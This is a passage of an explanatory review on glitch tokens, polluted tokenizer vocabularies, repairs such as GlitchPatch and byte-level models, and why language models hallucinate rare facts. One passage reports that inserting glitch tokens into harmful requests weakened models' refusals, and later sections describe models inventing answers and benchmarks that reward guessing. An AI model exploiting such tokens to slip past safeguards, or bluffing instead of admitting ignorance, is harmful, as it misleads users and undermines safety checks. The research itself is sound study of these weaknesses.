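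Land and Bartolo then test the 2 percent of the vocabulary with the most suspicious scores. For each token, they give the model several prompts in which repeating the token is the obvious continuation. If the token's probability stays below 1 percent in every prompt, they count it as under-trained. They typically confirm between 0.1 and 1 percent of a model's vocabulary as under-trained.

They also compared the scores with token counts from the public training data of OLMo, an open language model. The tokens with the most suspicious scores hardly occurred in that data. This directly links the odd embeddings to a shortage of training examples, which was not possible for GPT-3 with the evidence available.

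The test is strict, counting only tokens that the model gives a probability below 1 percent after a clear pattern of repetition. A good model gives a familiar token close to 100 percent in that position, so a token that stays below 1 percent is practically unavailable to the model. The test misses tokens that a model can copy but whose meaning it hasn't learned. Land and Bartolo also prompt the model with only 2 percent of the vocabulary, so their count can't exceed that share.

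### Why later counts are much higher

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat every vocabulary entry, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They call an entry a glitch token if the model fails even one of these tasks. They report that 17.17 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's meet this definition. Because the definition is so broad, these figures do not show that the problem has grown more than tenfold since 2024.

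| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Spelling and counting letters are hard for a different reason. A language model's input doesn't include a token's letters, so the model has to learn the spelling indirectly, for instance from text in which the same word is split into smaller tokens. A model can learn a token's meaning well and still miscount its letters. Llama-3.1-8B fails only the counting task on a quarter of its glitch tokens.

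Tang and colleagues reply that the models count correctly for at least 80 percent of each vocabulary, so the failures are specific to certain tokens and not a general weakness at counting. That is a fair point, but a token-specific failure can have causes other than a lack of training, since long or unusual strings are harder to count even if a model has seen them often.

Failures at repetition alone still amount to 7 to 10 percent, far above Land and Bartolo's figures, at least partly because the scoring differs. Tang and colleagues require the written answer to match the string exactly, while Land and Bartolo count a repetition as successful if the correct token reaches a probability of 1 percent. Tang and colleagues' glitch tokens also include "rastructure", a leftover piece of "Infrastructure" that resembles "bsite", which Rumbelow and Watkins put in the merely confused group.

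The two Llama models give another reason for caution. They have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has 6,148 more glitch tokens. If they were trained on much the same text, as models of one family usually are, the difference must come from how well each model uses that text, and the three-task count measures a model's skill as well as gaps in its training.

Language models often fail at ordinary tasks when the input contains glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and asked the models to answer questions about them, copy them exactly and complete code that contained them. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens. Average accuracy was 45.2 percent, and it rose to 67.8 percent when the models received the same strings split into better-learned pieces. So the tokens themselves caused a good part of the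 errors, but the models still failed about a third of the time, which suggests that many of the strings are simply difficult.

One of their examples resembles a hallucination in translation. Given "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, a model described a game about building forts. Given "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described a library of icons. The wrong answer presumably came from the recognizable part "fort". It was fluent, so a user who did not know the software might not have noticed the error.

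Glitch tokens seem to have little effect on how modern language models process the surrounding text. Tang and colleagues also asked about ordinary words next to a glitch token, and replacing the glitch token with better-learned pieces changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the glitch token had confused the model about those words, the replacement should have helped much more. It also lowered the average loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8 percent, a small but real effect. But in the Romanian–English model, inserting one UNK drastically lowered the score of the whole translation. The two results aren't directly comparable, because answering a question about a single word is easier than translating a sentence.

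### Chinese advertising phrases in GPT vocabularies

GPT-4o introduced a new vocabulary, which OpenAI kept for o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and its open models. It contains about 1,660 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of twelve native speakers, using a search engine, labelled 773 of these tokens, or 46.6 percent, as polluted. Of the polluted tokens, 459 concern online gambling and 219 pornography. The rest relate to video sites or unofficial game servers, or are odd phrases such as "leave something for the master".

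The vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no such tokens, and the figure for Qwen's was 1 percent. But the category is broad enough that the 17 polluted tokens a detector found in DeepSeek's vocabulary include the ordinary Chinese expressions for "sex life" and "play game". This breadth matters less for GPT-4o because gambling advertisements dominate its list.

Zhang and colleagues asked several models to explain each token and to repeat it exactly. DeepSeek-V3, whose vocabulary does not contain these tokens, judged the explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

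| Model | Explain, normal | Explain, polluted | Repeat, normal | Repeat, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (old vocabulary) | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo serves as a control because it received the same phrases in smaller pieces. It repeated all of them, so the phrases are not inherently hard to copy. But it explained them less well than normal tokens, by 14 percentage points, compared with 44 for GPT-4o. Some of the loss in the other models surely has the same cause. The comparison would be cleaner if one model had received each phrase both as a single token and in pieces, because GPT-4 Turbo differs from the others in more than its vocabulary.

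Zhang and colleagues assume that the advertising phrases were present in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, but absent from the later stages that train it to answer users. The model would then have learned which phrases occur together without learning what to do with them in a conversation. This differs from the simplest explanation, which would be that OpenAI built the vocabulary from unfiltered web pages and removed the advertisements before training the models.

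The models tended to respond to one polluted token with others, which supports this view because a model that had never seen the phrases could hardly produce related ones. Zhang and colleagues also examined a Chinese news page from mC4, a public web collection. Most of the page was ordinary news, but gambling phrases filled its beginning and end, and one occurred 67 times. A single page from a public collection is weak evidence about OpenAI's training data, and Zhang and colleagues present the idea as an assumption.

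They also tried to work out from the vocabulary how common such text was. Since BPE creates frequent tokens first, a token's number gives a rough idea of its frequency. They fitted the relation

$$F(i) = a\, i^{\,b}$$

to public collections, where $i$ is the token's number, $F$ its frequency, and $b$ is negative. When they tested the method on mC4, it put the polluted share of the Chinese text at 3.13 percent, compared with a true value of 2.14 percent.

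For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese training text. To check the estimate, they mixed such pages into a public collection in that proportion and ran BPE on the result. Her name became token number 181,497, close to its actual number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946.

They also report that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好" ("hello"), which is token number 188,633. This factor can't come from the fitted relation, under which tokens with such similar numbers should be almost equally frequent. It seems to come from a second formula, which multiplies frequency by length. The name has five characters and the greeting two, so at equal frequency the name would take up about 2.5 times as much text.

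Another limitation, common to all inferences from a vocabulary, is that the method describes the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, not necessarily the text it used to train the model. The r/counting usernames suggest how far the two can differ. If OpenAI removed the spam before training, the 0.5 percent figure would not apply to GPT-4o's training text.

### Advertising phrases that nobody typed

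In 2026, Chinese advertising phrases also appeared in the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in ChatGPT's conversation titles. Journalists have only inferred the cause, since outsiders can't inspect the training data. These phrases are failures of output, so they need a different explanation from a model's inability to read or repeat a token in the prompt.

A complete lack of training is unlikely to explain why a model writes a phrase unprompted, because phrases it never encountered should be among the least likely for it to write. Such a phrase more likely occurred in training, perhaps very often and in unusual contexts, like the gambling phrases around the news page. That would fit the proposal of Zhang and colleagues better than the idea that OpenAI had filtered out all the spam.

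In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looked for traces of such text in the output embeddings using singular value decomposition. This method splits the embedding table into directions and ranks them by how much of the table's content each accounts for. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 leading directions in three models. In the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, several lists contained words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. These words appeared in both the base model and the version tuned for conversation, so they came from pretraining and the later tuning did not remove them.

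The ranking of directions is a poor substitute for counting how often words appear in the training text. Words that cluster along a leading direction look over-represented, and certainly not under-trained, but in Gemma-2-2B the top direction consists of English words in spellings from the eighteenth century and earlier, with the long "s" that resembles an "f". These can't be the most frequent words in Gemma's training text, and they probably stand out because they behave so much alike. The same could be true of the words in the Qwen model. Miyashita did not print those words, so readers can't tell whether they are advertisements.

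A vocabulary can contain both untrained and over-represented tokens. Miyashita used a different score to find the glitch token "植物百科通" (roughly "plant encyclopedia") in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The token was already well known among Chinese and Japanese users.

People now also use "glitch" for failures unrelated to badly learned tokens. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 post, *Opus 5 glitch text*, as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5. The text is "see the below". Any model has seen each of these common English words millions of times, so an under-trained vocabulary entry can't be the cause. Tang and colleagues also cite a bug report about ChatGPT 6 repeating tokens endlessly, but translation models fell into such loops on ordinary sentences, so a loop alone isn't evidence of a glitch token. A simple check would be to test the tokens involved one at a time, as Land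 and Bartolo do. If the model can repeat each of them without difficulty, something else caused the failure.

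## Splitting words differently: repairs, and models that read bytes

If a model misreads "fortawesome" but understands "fort awesome", the problem is probably a bad token rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. This test isn't conclusive, because the space changes the text and marks where one word ends. A stricter test keeps the string the same and changes only the tokens. This is usually possible because the vocabulary contains several sets of tokens that spell the same string, although the tokenizer always picks the same set. If the model succeeds with another set, the original token caused the failure. If it fails with every set, the string may be difficult in itself, or the model may not know the word.

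### Deleting merge rules

Tang and colleagues first tried the simplest way to force a different split, which was to delete merge rules. BPE creates "rastructure" by joining smaller pieces, so the pieces stay separate without the rule that joins them. The team deleted the final merge rule of every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, then retested both vocabularies on repetition, spelling and counting letters.

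Deleting these merge rules fixed 36.8 percent of the glitch tokens in the Llama model and 40.7 percent in the Qwen model, but it also broke normal tokens. In the Qwen vocabulary, BPE builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". Without the rule that forms "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed the tests on a common word it had handled before. In the Llama model, the deletions fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, so the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2 to 18.9 percent.

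Deleting earlier merges as well, which made the pieces smaller, did not reliably fix more tokens. At the second level, the share of fixed tokens fell to 33.1 percent for Llama and rose to 44.2 percent for Qwen. At the third level, it rose to 37.8 percent for Llama and fell to 38.6 percent for Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew at every level.

### Choosing pieces for each token

GlitchPatch, the method that Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the merge rules alone and looks for a separate replacement for each glitch token:

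1. It finds ways to spell the glitch token with vocabulary entries that passed all three tests. These may be any normal entries, including ones that BPE never used to build the token, but the replacement may add at most eight tokens.
2. It ranks these spellings by how often each piece, and each pair of neighbouring pieces, failed in short trial prompts. It keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each of the eight into complete prompts. A candidate must pass three check tests, and twelve further prompts determine its utility.
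4. The candidate with the highest utility must pass four new tests. If it fails any of them, the original token stays.
5. When someone uses the model, a small program compares the input tokens with the finished table and swaps the numbers of those it lists. The text, the tokenizer and the model stay the same.

The utility is the share of the twelve prompts that the replacement newly gets right, minus twice the share of previously correct prompts that it gets wrong, minus a small charge for extra length. Suppose the model got six prompts right with the original token. A replacement with three pieces gains five of the other six but loses one:

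$$\frac{5}{12} - 2\cdot\frac{1}{6} - 0.02\cdot\frac{2}{8} \approx 0.08$$

This is above the required minimum of 0.05. If the replacement lost two prompts, the result would be negative and GlitchPatch would reject it.

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5 to 91.0 percent. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.9 to 2.3 percent. No normal token got worse, but the design guarantees this because the table contains only glitch tokens. On ordinary benchmarks, the program changed the input in 489 cases across the ten models, which turned five wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones.

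GlitchPatch also fixed 82.2 percent of the tokens that models failed at simply repeating, so most of its gain must come from something other than easier spelling and counting. Smaller pieces may make those two tasks easier however well the model has learned the original token.

The success of a repair depends heavily on how the token is split. In three of the models, splitting every glitch token into the two parts that BPE had joined fixed 38 to 44 percent of them, and splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54 percent. GlitchPatch fixed 85 to 89 percent of the same tokens. A failure with one alternative split is therefore weak evidence that the word itself is hard. However, trying eight candidate splits gives each string several chances to succeed by luck. The final tests used new wordings to guard against this, and on Qwen3.8-27B the top-ranked candidate alone still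 fixed 71.8 percent.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 5 percent of the glitch tokens have no replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell. The table also works only for one version of a model. Because it changes only the input, it can't stop a model from writing an advertising phrase that the user didn't type.

### Repairs inside the model

Earlier repairs change the model itself. GlitchProber corrects activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, while the model runs. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. GlitchCleaner trains a small extra network that activates when a glitch token appears. Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on the same ten models.

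| Repair | Changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small network | 70.7% | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.1% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

Editing a poorly trained embedding works less well than avoiding it. One likely reason is that the embedding's neighbours can be unrelated to the string, so mixing them in adds little information about it, whereas replacement pieces at least contain the string's letters. GlitchPatch also has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses its replacements using the same three kinds of task that determine the final score.

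The gap was smaller on a different task. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, and three unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of them. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1 percent and GlitchEdit to 8.8 percent. The requests were worded the same each time, so a few badly learned tokens had evidently weakened the models' refusals.

### Unusual splits of ordinary text

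GlitchPatch depends on models being able to read token sequences that their tokenizers never produce. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this ability on ordinary text in *Broken Tokens?*. They gave three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to answer users) questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept.

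| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages are somewhat inflated, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can score points by guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0 to 32.4 percent when it read single characters. That is 42 percent of its original score, but guessing alone would get about 25 percent of the questions right. The Qwen model lost only 2.6 points on the same questions, so the ability to read single characters varies greatly between models of similar size.

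For some tasks, models do better when text is split differently from the tokenizer's default. Llama-3.1 groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. When program code was split into characters, accuracy at choosing the correct description of the code rose from 68.6 to 82.9 percent.

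Models without instruction tuning did far worse. When a request for a recipe was split into single characters, a base model replied "I aam glade tio hear" and went on in the same style. It could still read the words, since both the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat more than 90 percent of oddly split words. But both versions did little better than chance at picking out the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but oddly split.

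Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat the odd split as bad spelling. The base model continues the text in that style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question looks. A further experiment supports this. When they tuned a small model without the markers that separate a question from its answer, only 7 percent of the words in its replies to such prompts were common English words, compared with 79 percent after normal tuning. In these cases the fault arises while the model is generating text, after it has correctly interpreted much of the input.

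### Well-trained tokens in unfamiliar pairs

The tokens in an unusual split can also depend too much on their usual neighbours. UTF-8 stores an English letter as one byte but a Hindi letter or a Chinese character as three. BPE merges bytes regardless of where characters end, and Land and Bartolo point out that the leftover tokens can include parts of characters as well as parts of words.

In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined tokens that contain incomplete characters into strings like "ट能", a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character. In Qwen2.5, the first token holds the first two bytes of the Hindi letter, and the second holds its last byte and the whole Chinese character. The second token may well come from 機能, a common word for "function" whose first character ends in the same byte. The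 model could have seen this token many times, but almost never after the first two bytes of a Hindi letter.

They used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, as measured by Land and Bartolo's embedding scores. They paired tokens from different writing systems so that the pairs were unlikely to have occurred in training. For comparison, they formed pairs of complete tokens with similar scores. They counted a failure to repeat a string as a hallucination only if it happened with all four of their prompts. They then split the strings from the incomplete pairs again at the boundaries between characters. The table gives the percentage of strings that failed.

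| Model | Complete tokens | Incomplete tokens | Same strings, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 48 | 5 |
| Exaone | 20 | 77 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 33 | 12 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 73 | 1 |
| Command-R | 8 | 49 | 55 |

These failures seem to come from tokens that mean little without their usual neighbour. Rare tokens can't explain them, and the low failure rates for complete tokens suggest that an odd pairing alone is not enough. The new split reduced failures in four of the five models, even though it was unfamiliar and gave the model more tokens to copy. It did not help Command-R, and Jang and colleagues could not establish why. In Exaone, half of the strings still failed, so some are apparently hard for that model however they are split.

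This is compatible with the results of Zheng and colleagues. Their pieces were mostly whole letters and word fragments in sensible English text, where the surrounding words help a model work out a damaged one. "ट能" has no meaning to help the model, and a rough understanding is not enough to repeat it exactly. Jang and colleagues also searched for weak points, so their percentages do not measure how often ordinary users will encounter them. Developers could avoid the problem by forbidding merges across character boundaries before training a model.

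### Training on varied splits

A model can also learn from more than one split of the same word. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) makes the tokenizer skip each possible merge with 10 percent probability during training, so "unrelated" is sometimes one token and sometimes "un" and "related" or a longer series of pieces. When the trained model translates, the tokenizer applies every merge as usual.

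The varied splits train the model more often on the pieces it needs for rare words, which ordinary BPE often merges into longer tokens. After training with BPE-dropout, tokens with similar spellings had more similar embeddings, and the embeddings of rare tokens were no longer separated from the rest.

BPE-dropout improved translation in all 12 directions that Provilkov and colleagues tested, by up to 2.3 BLEU points. The gain on clean text shrank as the training data grew, but the gain on misspelled text remained substantial. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, the gain was 0.5 points on clean text and 1.7 points when about one word in ten contained an error. The models were trained without added misspellings. Misspellings still lowered the scores, but BPE-dropout reduced the decline by 28 to 44 percent across the four comparisons.

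The random splits also produce a few pieces that are missing from the vocabulary, so UNK appears in training. In one English training text with a 32,000-entry vocabulary, UNK made up about 0.6 percent of the tokens. Provilkov and colleagues suggest that training on UNK in this way could make a model more reliable when it later receives unknown tokens. If the Romanian–English model failed because it had never learned an embedding for UNK, this remedy would be easy to test on it.

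The same idea works for language models. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice puzzles about the letters in words. After ordinary tuning it solved 94.0 percent, but random splits lowered this by 29.8 points. Tuning on sufficiently varied splits almost eliminated the loss and did not slow the finished model. Deliberately searching for the most harmful split did much more damage, reducing the ordinarily tuned model to 6.1 percent and the most robust of the others to 69.6 percent. Varied training therefore protects less against deliberate attacks than against random splits. *StochasTok* (2025) reports that brief additional training on random splits improved the already finished GPT-2's grasp of the letters inside its tokens.

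### Reading bytes

A model that reads single bytes needs only 256 tokens and a few special symbols to represent any character. It also has no tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp", because nearly every byte that valid text can contain occurs often in a large training collection.

Tokenizers that start from bytes and then merge them don't give the same guarantee. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, includes three tokenizers whose vocabularies lack some byte values. The training program added only the bytes that occurred in its English sample, so these tokenizers can't represent any others.

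Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch. On CUTE, a test of operations on the letters and words in a text, the largest subword model scored 80.8 percent and the smallest byte model scored 99.2 percent. The byte models also predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters. But they process about four times as many tokens for the same text, and the subword models predicted text better when both used the same amount of computation. The byte models had embeddings for short runs of bytes as well as for single bytes.

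CUTE measures how well a model handles letters, which is different from coping with noisy text. Small units also don't prevent hallucination. The character-level translation models of Shi and colleagues still produced a few translations unrelated to the source.

Developers can convert a trained model to read bytes instead of training a new one from scratch. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) reduced the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training it for 179 hours on eight processors. Its CUTE score rose from 75.2 to 84.0 percent, and its score on a similar test in Chinese rose from 81.6 to 93.9. When neither version reasoned step by step before answering, they found no clear difference between the converted model and the original on four of seven general benchmarks. On others, the converted model lost 4 to 6 points.

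The main drawback is speed. The converted model writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original's rate and takes 6.5 times as long to read a text of 64,000 bytes. Some newer designs group bytes into larger units inside the model, which reduces the computation needed for reading. According to *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026), they usually still write one byte at a time. Byte models can also write sequences that form no valid character. In one sample, nearly half of the converted model's answers repeated a run of eight tokens, so removing rare tokens did not remove repetition.

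Reading bytes also does not supply knowledge. The converted model became worse at giving the pronunciation and stroke count of Chinese characters. The original had one token for most common characters and could store such facts there, while the converted model must connect them with a sequence of three bytes. Zhang and colleagues saw a more complete failure midway through training, when their model had learned from dictionaries and conversations which bytes form which characters. It could read Chinese, and it correctly answered 11 or 12 of 12 questions about technical terms when the terms stayed in English, but it could not give the Chinese equivalent of any of 12 English terms. It gave all 12 correctly after it had read more text, much of it from Wikipedia.

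## Rare names and invented words in prompts to language models

In the opening example of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. An unusual token is an unlikely cause, since the dates consist of common digits and the model could surely have repeated the name. The model lacked the link between the name and the date, and splitting the words into different tokens could not have supplied it.

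A rare fact is therefore a different problem from a rare token, although the two often occur together because the names of people who are seldom written about are also rare in text. The model had learned the token "fortawesome" badly, but it could describe the icon library of that name once the name was split into two pieces. In the case of Kalai's birthday, the model had learned the tokens well but did not know the fact.

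### Features for known and unknown names

A model that could detect such gaps could decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google:

1. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them.
2. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They left out everything in between.
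3. They took the model's internal vector at the last token of each name and broke it down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a vector as the sum of a few directions, or features, from a list of many thousands.
4. For each feature $j$ they compared how often it was active on the two groups of names:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active on 80 percent of the unknown players and 10 percent of the known ones would score 0.7. To find a general signal, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the feature for which that score was highest. They found a feature for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

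The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Every word in the song title is ordinary, so the feature responds to more than unfamiliar tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, probably because the earlier layers first have to combine the tokens of a name. The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

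To find out whether the features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model. They added a multiple of the feature's direction $d_j$ to the internal vector $x$ while the model was reading the question:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

The researchers tested this on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made the two-billion-parameter model refuse to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case the model made up an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

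The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Some attention heads late in the model retrieve facts from the last token of a name, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name reduced their attention to it.

The researchers changed the suspected cause directly, but their choice of $\alpha$ made the added vector about twice as long as the original, so the model may have faced conditions that never arise in ordinary use. Their definition of "unknown" also leaves out names about which the model gets a single fact right, and those may be the most dangerous.

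### Half-known names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. The "known entity" features stay inactive for the invented name Michael Batkin, and the model responds that it has no information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently responded that Batkin plays chess.

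According to Anthropic, the same thing can happen without any intervention if the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, so the model gives an answer anyway. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when Anthropic's researchers strongly suppressed them. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

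If this account is right, the risk of a made-up answer should be highest for names that the model has seen often enough to recognize but too rarely to have learned much about, rather than for the rarest names. A direct test would plot the rate of made-up answers against how often each name occurs in the training text, including the middle group that Ferrando and colleagues left out.

The two groups disagree on which feature has more influence. In the small Gemma model, adding the unknown-name feature was enough to make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. In Claude, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, while activating the "known answer" features readily made it invent an answer. The models and methods differ, so both results may be correct, but it is too early to say that all language models share one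 circuit.

A signal inside the model doesn't guarantee suitable behaviour either. *Abstention geometry* reports that a simple classifier could tell from Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors whether a question was answerable, with 97.4 percent accuracy averaged over the two classes. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions. Similarly, when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes".

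### Facts that occur once in the training text

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model should be expected to make up rare facts even if its training text is free of errors. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can learn a person's birthday only if the training text contains it. Alan Turing found a way to use the facts that occur exactly once in a collection of text to estimate the share that are missing from it.

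Suppose ten sentences in a text state someone's birthday. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two come from obituaries of different people, neither mentioned anywhere else in the text. Two of the ten sentences are about someone who appears only once, so the "singleton rate" is 0.2. Turing's estimate gives the next such sentence about a 20 percent chance of being about someone missing from the text.

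The estimate uses the number of facts seen once in training to infer how many were never seen. It does not imply that models forget facts they have seen only once, and it would be the same even if a model had memorized both obituaries.

The theorem turns this estimate into a lower limit on the error rate:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers and the probability of those answers in the training data. The limit holds with at least 99 percent probability.

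For birthdays, $E$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the limit depends on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Third term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarize their result as an error rate of at least 20 percent, a good approximation only for a very large collection. They also prove that, with 100 million examples, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1 percent, so the lower bound is nearly exact at that size.

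A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" for everyone it has not read about. If the training text always gives a date, however, this model assigns all its probability to "I don't know" in 20 percent of cases where the text has a date. Then $\delta$ is 0.2 and the limit falls below zero. Ordinary pretraining discourages this, because it heavily penalizes a model for giving the actual next words a low probability. The theorem therefore applies to base models, before any further training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

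The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Real facts are less arbitrary, since a surname often gives a clue to nationality. And it assumes that users ask about the same people as often as the training text mentions them. If they ask more about obscure people, the error rate should be higher.

The result builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know". That paper notes that any model that gives every string some probability must hallucinate occasionally, so the interesting question is how often. *Innovation* (2026) finds that one version of the older limit gives no information once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Removing this restriction requires another assumption about the facts.

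### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a blind guess at a birthday, with an expected score of 1/365, is better than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who choose the models with the best scores therefore favour those that guess.

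Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs nine points. For a model that is 80 percent sure and one that is 95 percent sure, the expected scores are

$$0.8 - 0.2\cdot 9 = -1.0 \qquad\qquad 0.95 - 0.05\cdot 9 = 0.5$$

so only the second should answer. The calculation is sound, but it concerns incentives. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from test scores, and finding out would require training otherwise identical models under both scoring rules.

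### Two names for one drug

Many drugs have both a generic name and a brand name, such as ibuprofen and Advil. Swapping one name for the other in a question about a patient should not change the answer. Jack Gallifant and colleagues studied such swaps in 2024, and in their paper's title they describe language models as "surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks".

A model may score lower after a substance's name is swapped for a less familiar one because it doesn't connect the new name with the substance, or because it memorized the original question from its training data, in which case any change of wording would hurt. Asking the model separately which substance the brand name refers to would help to distinguish these causes. If it answers correctly but still fails the exam question, the failure isn't due to a missing link between the name and the substance.

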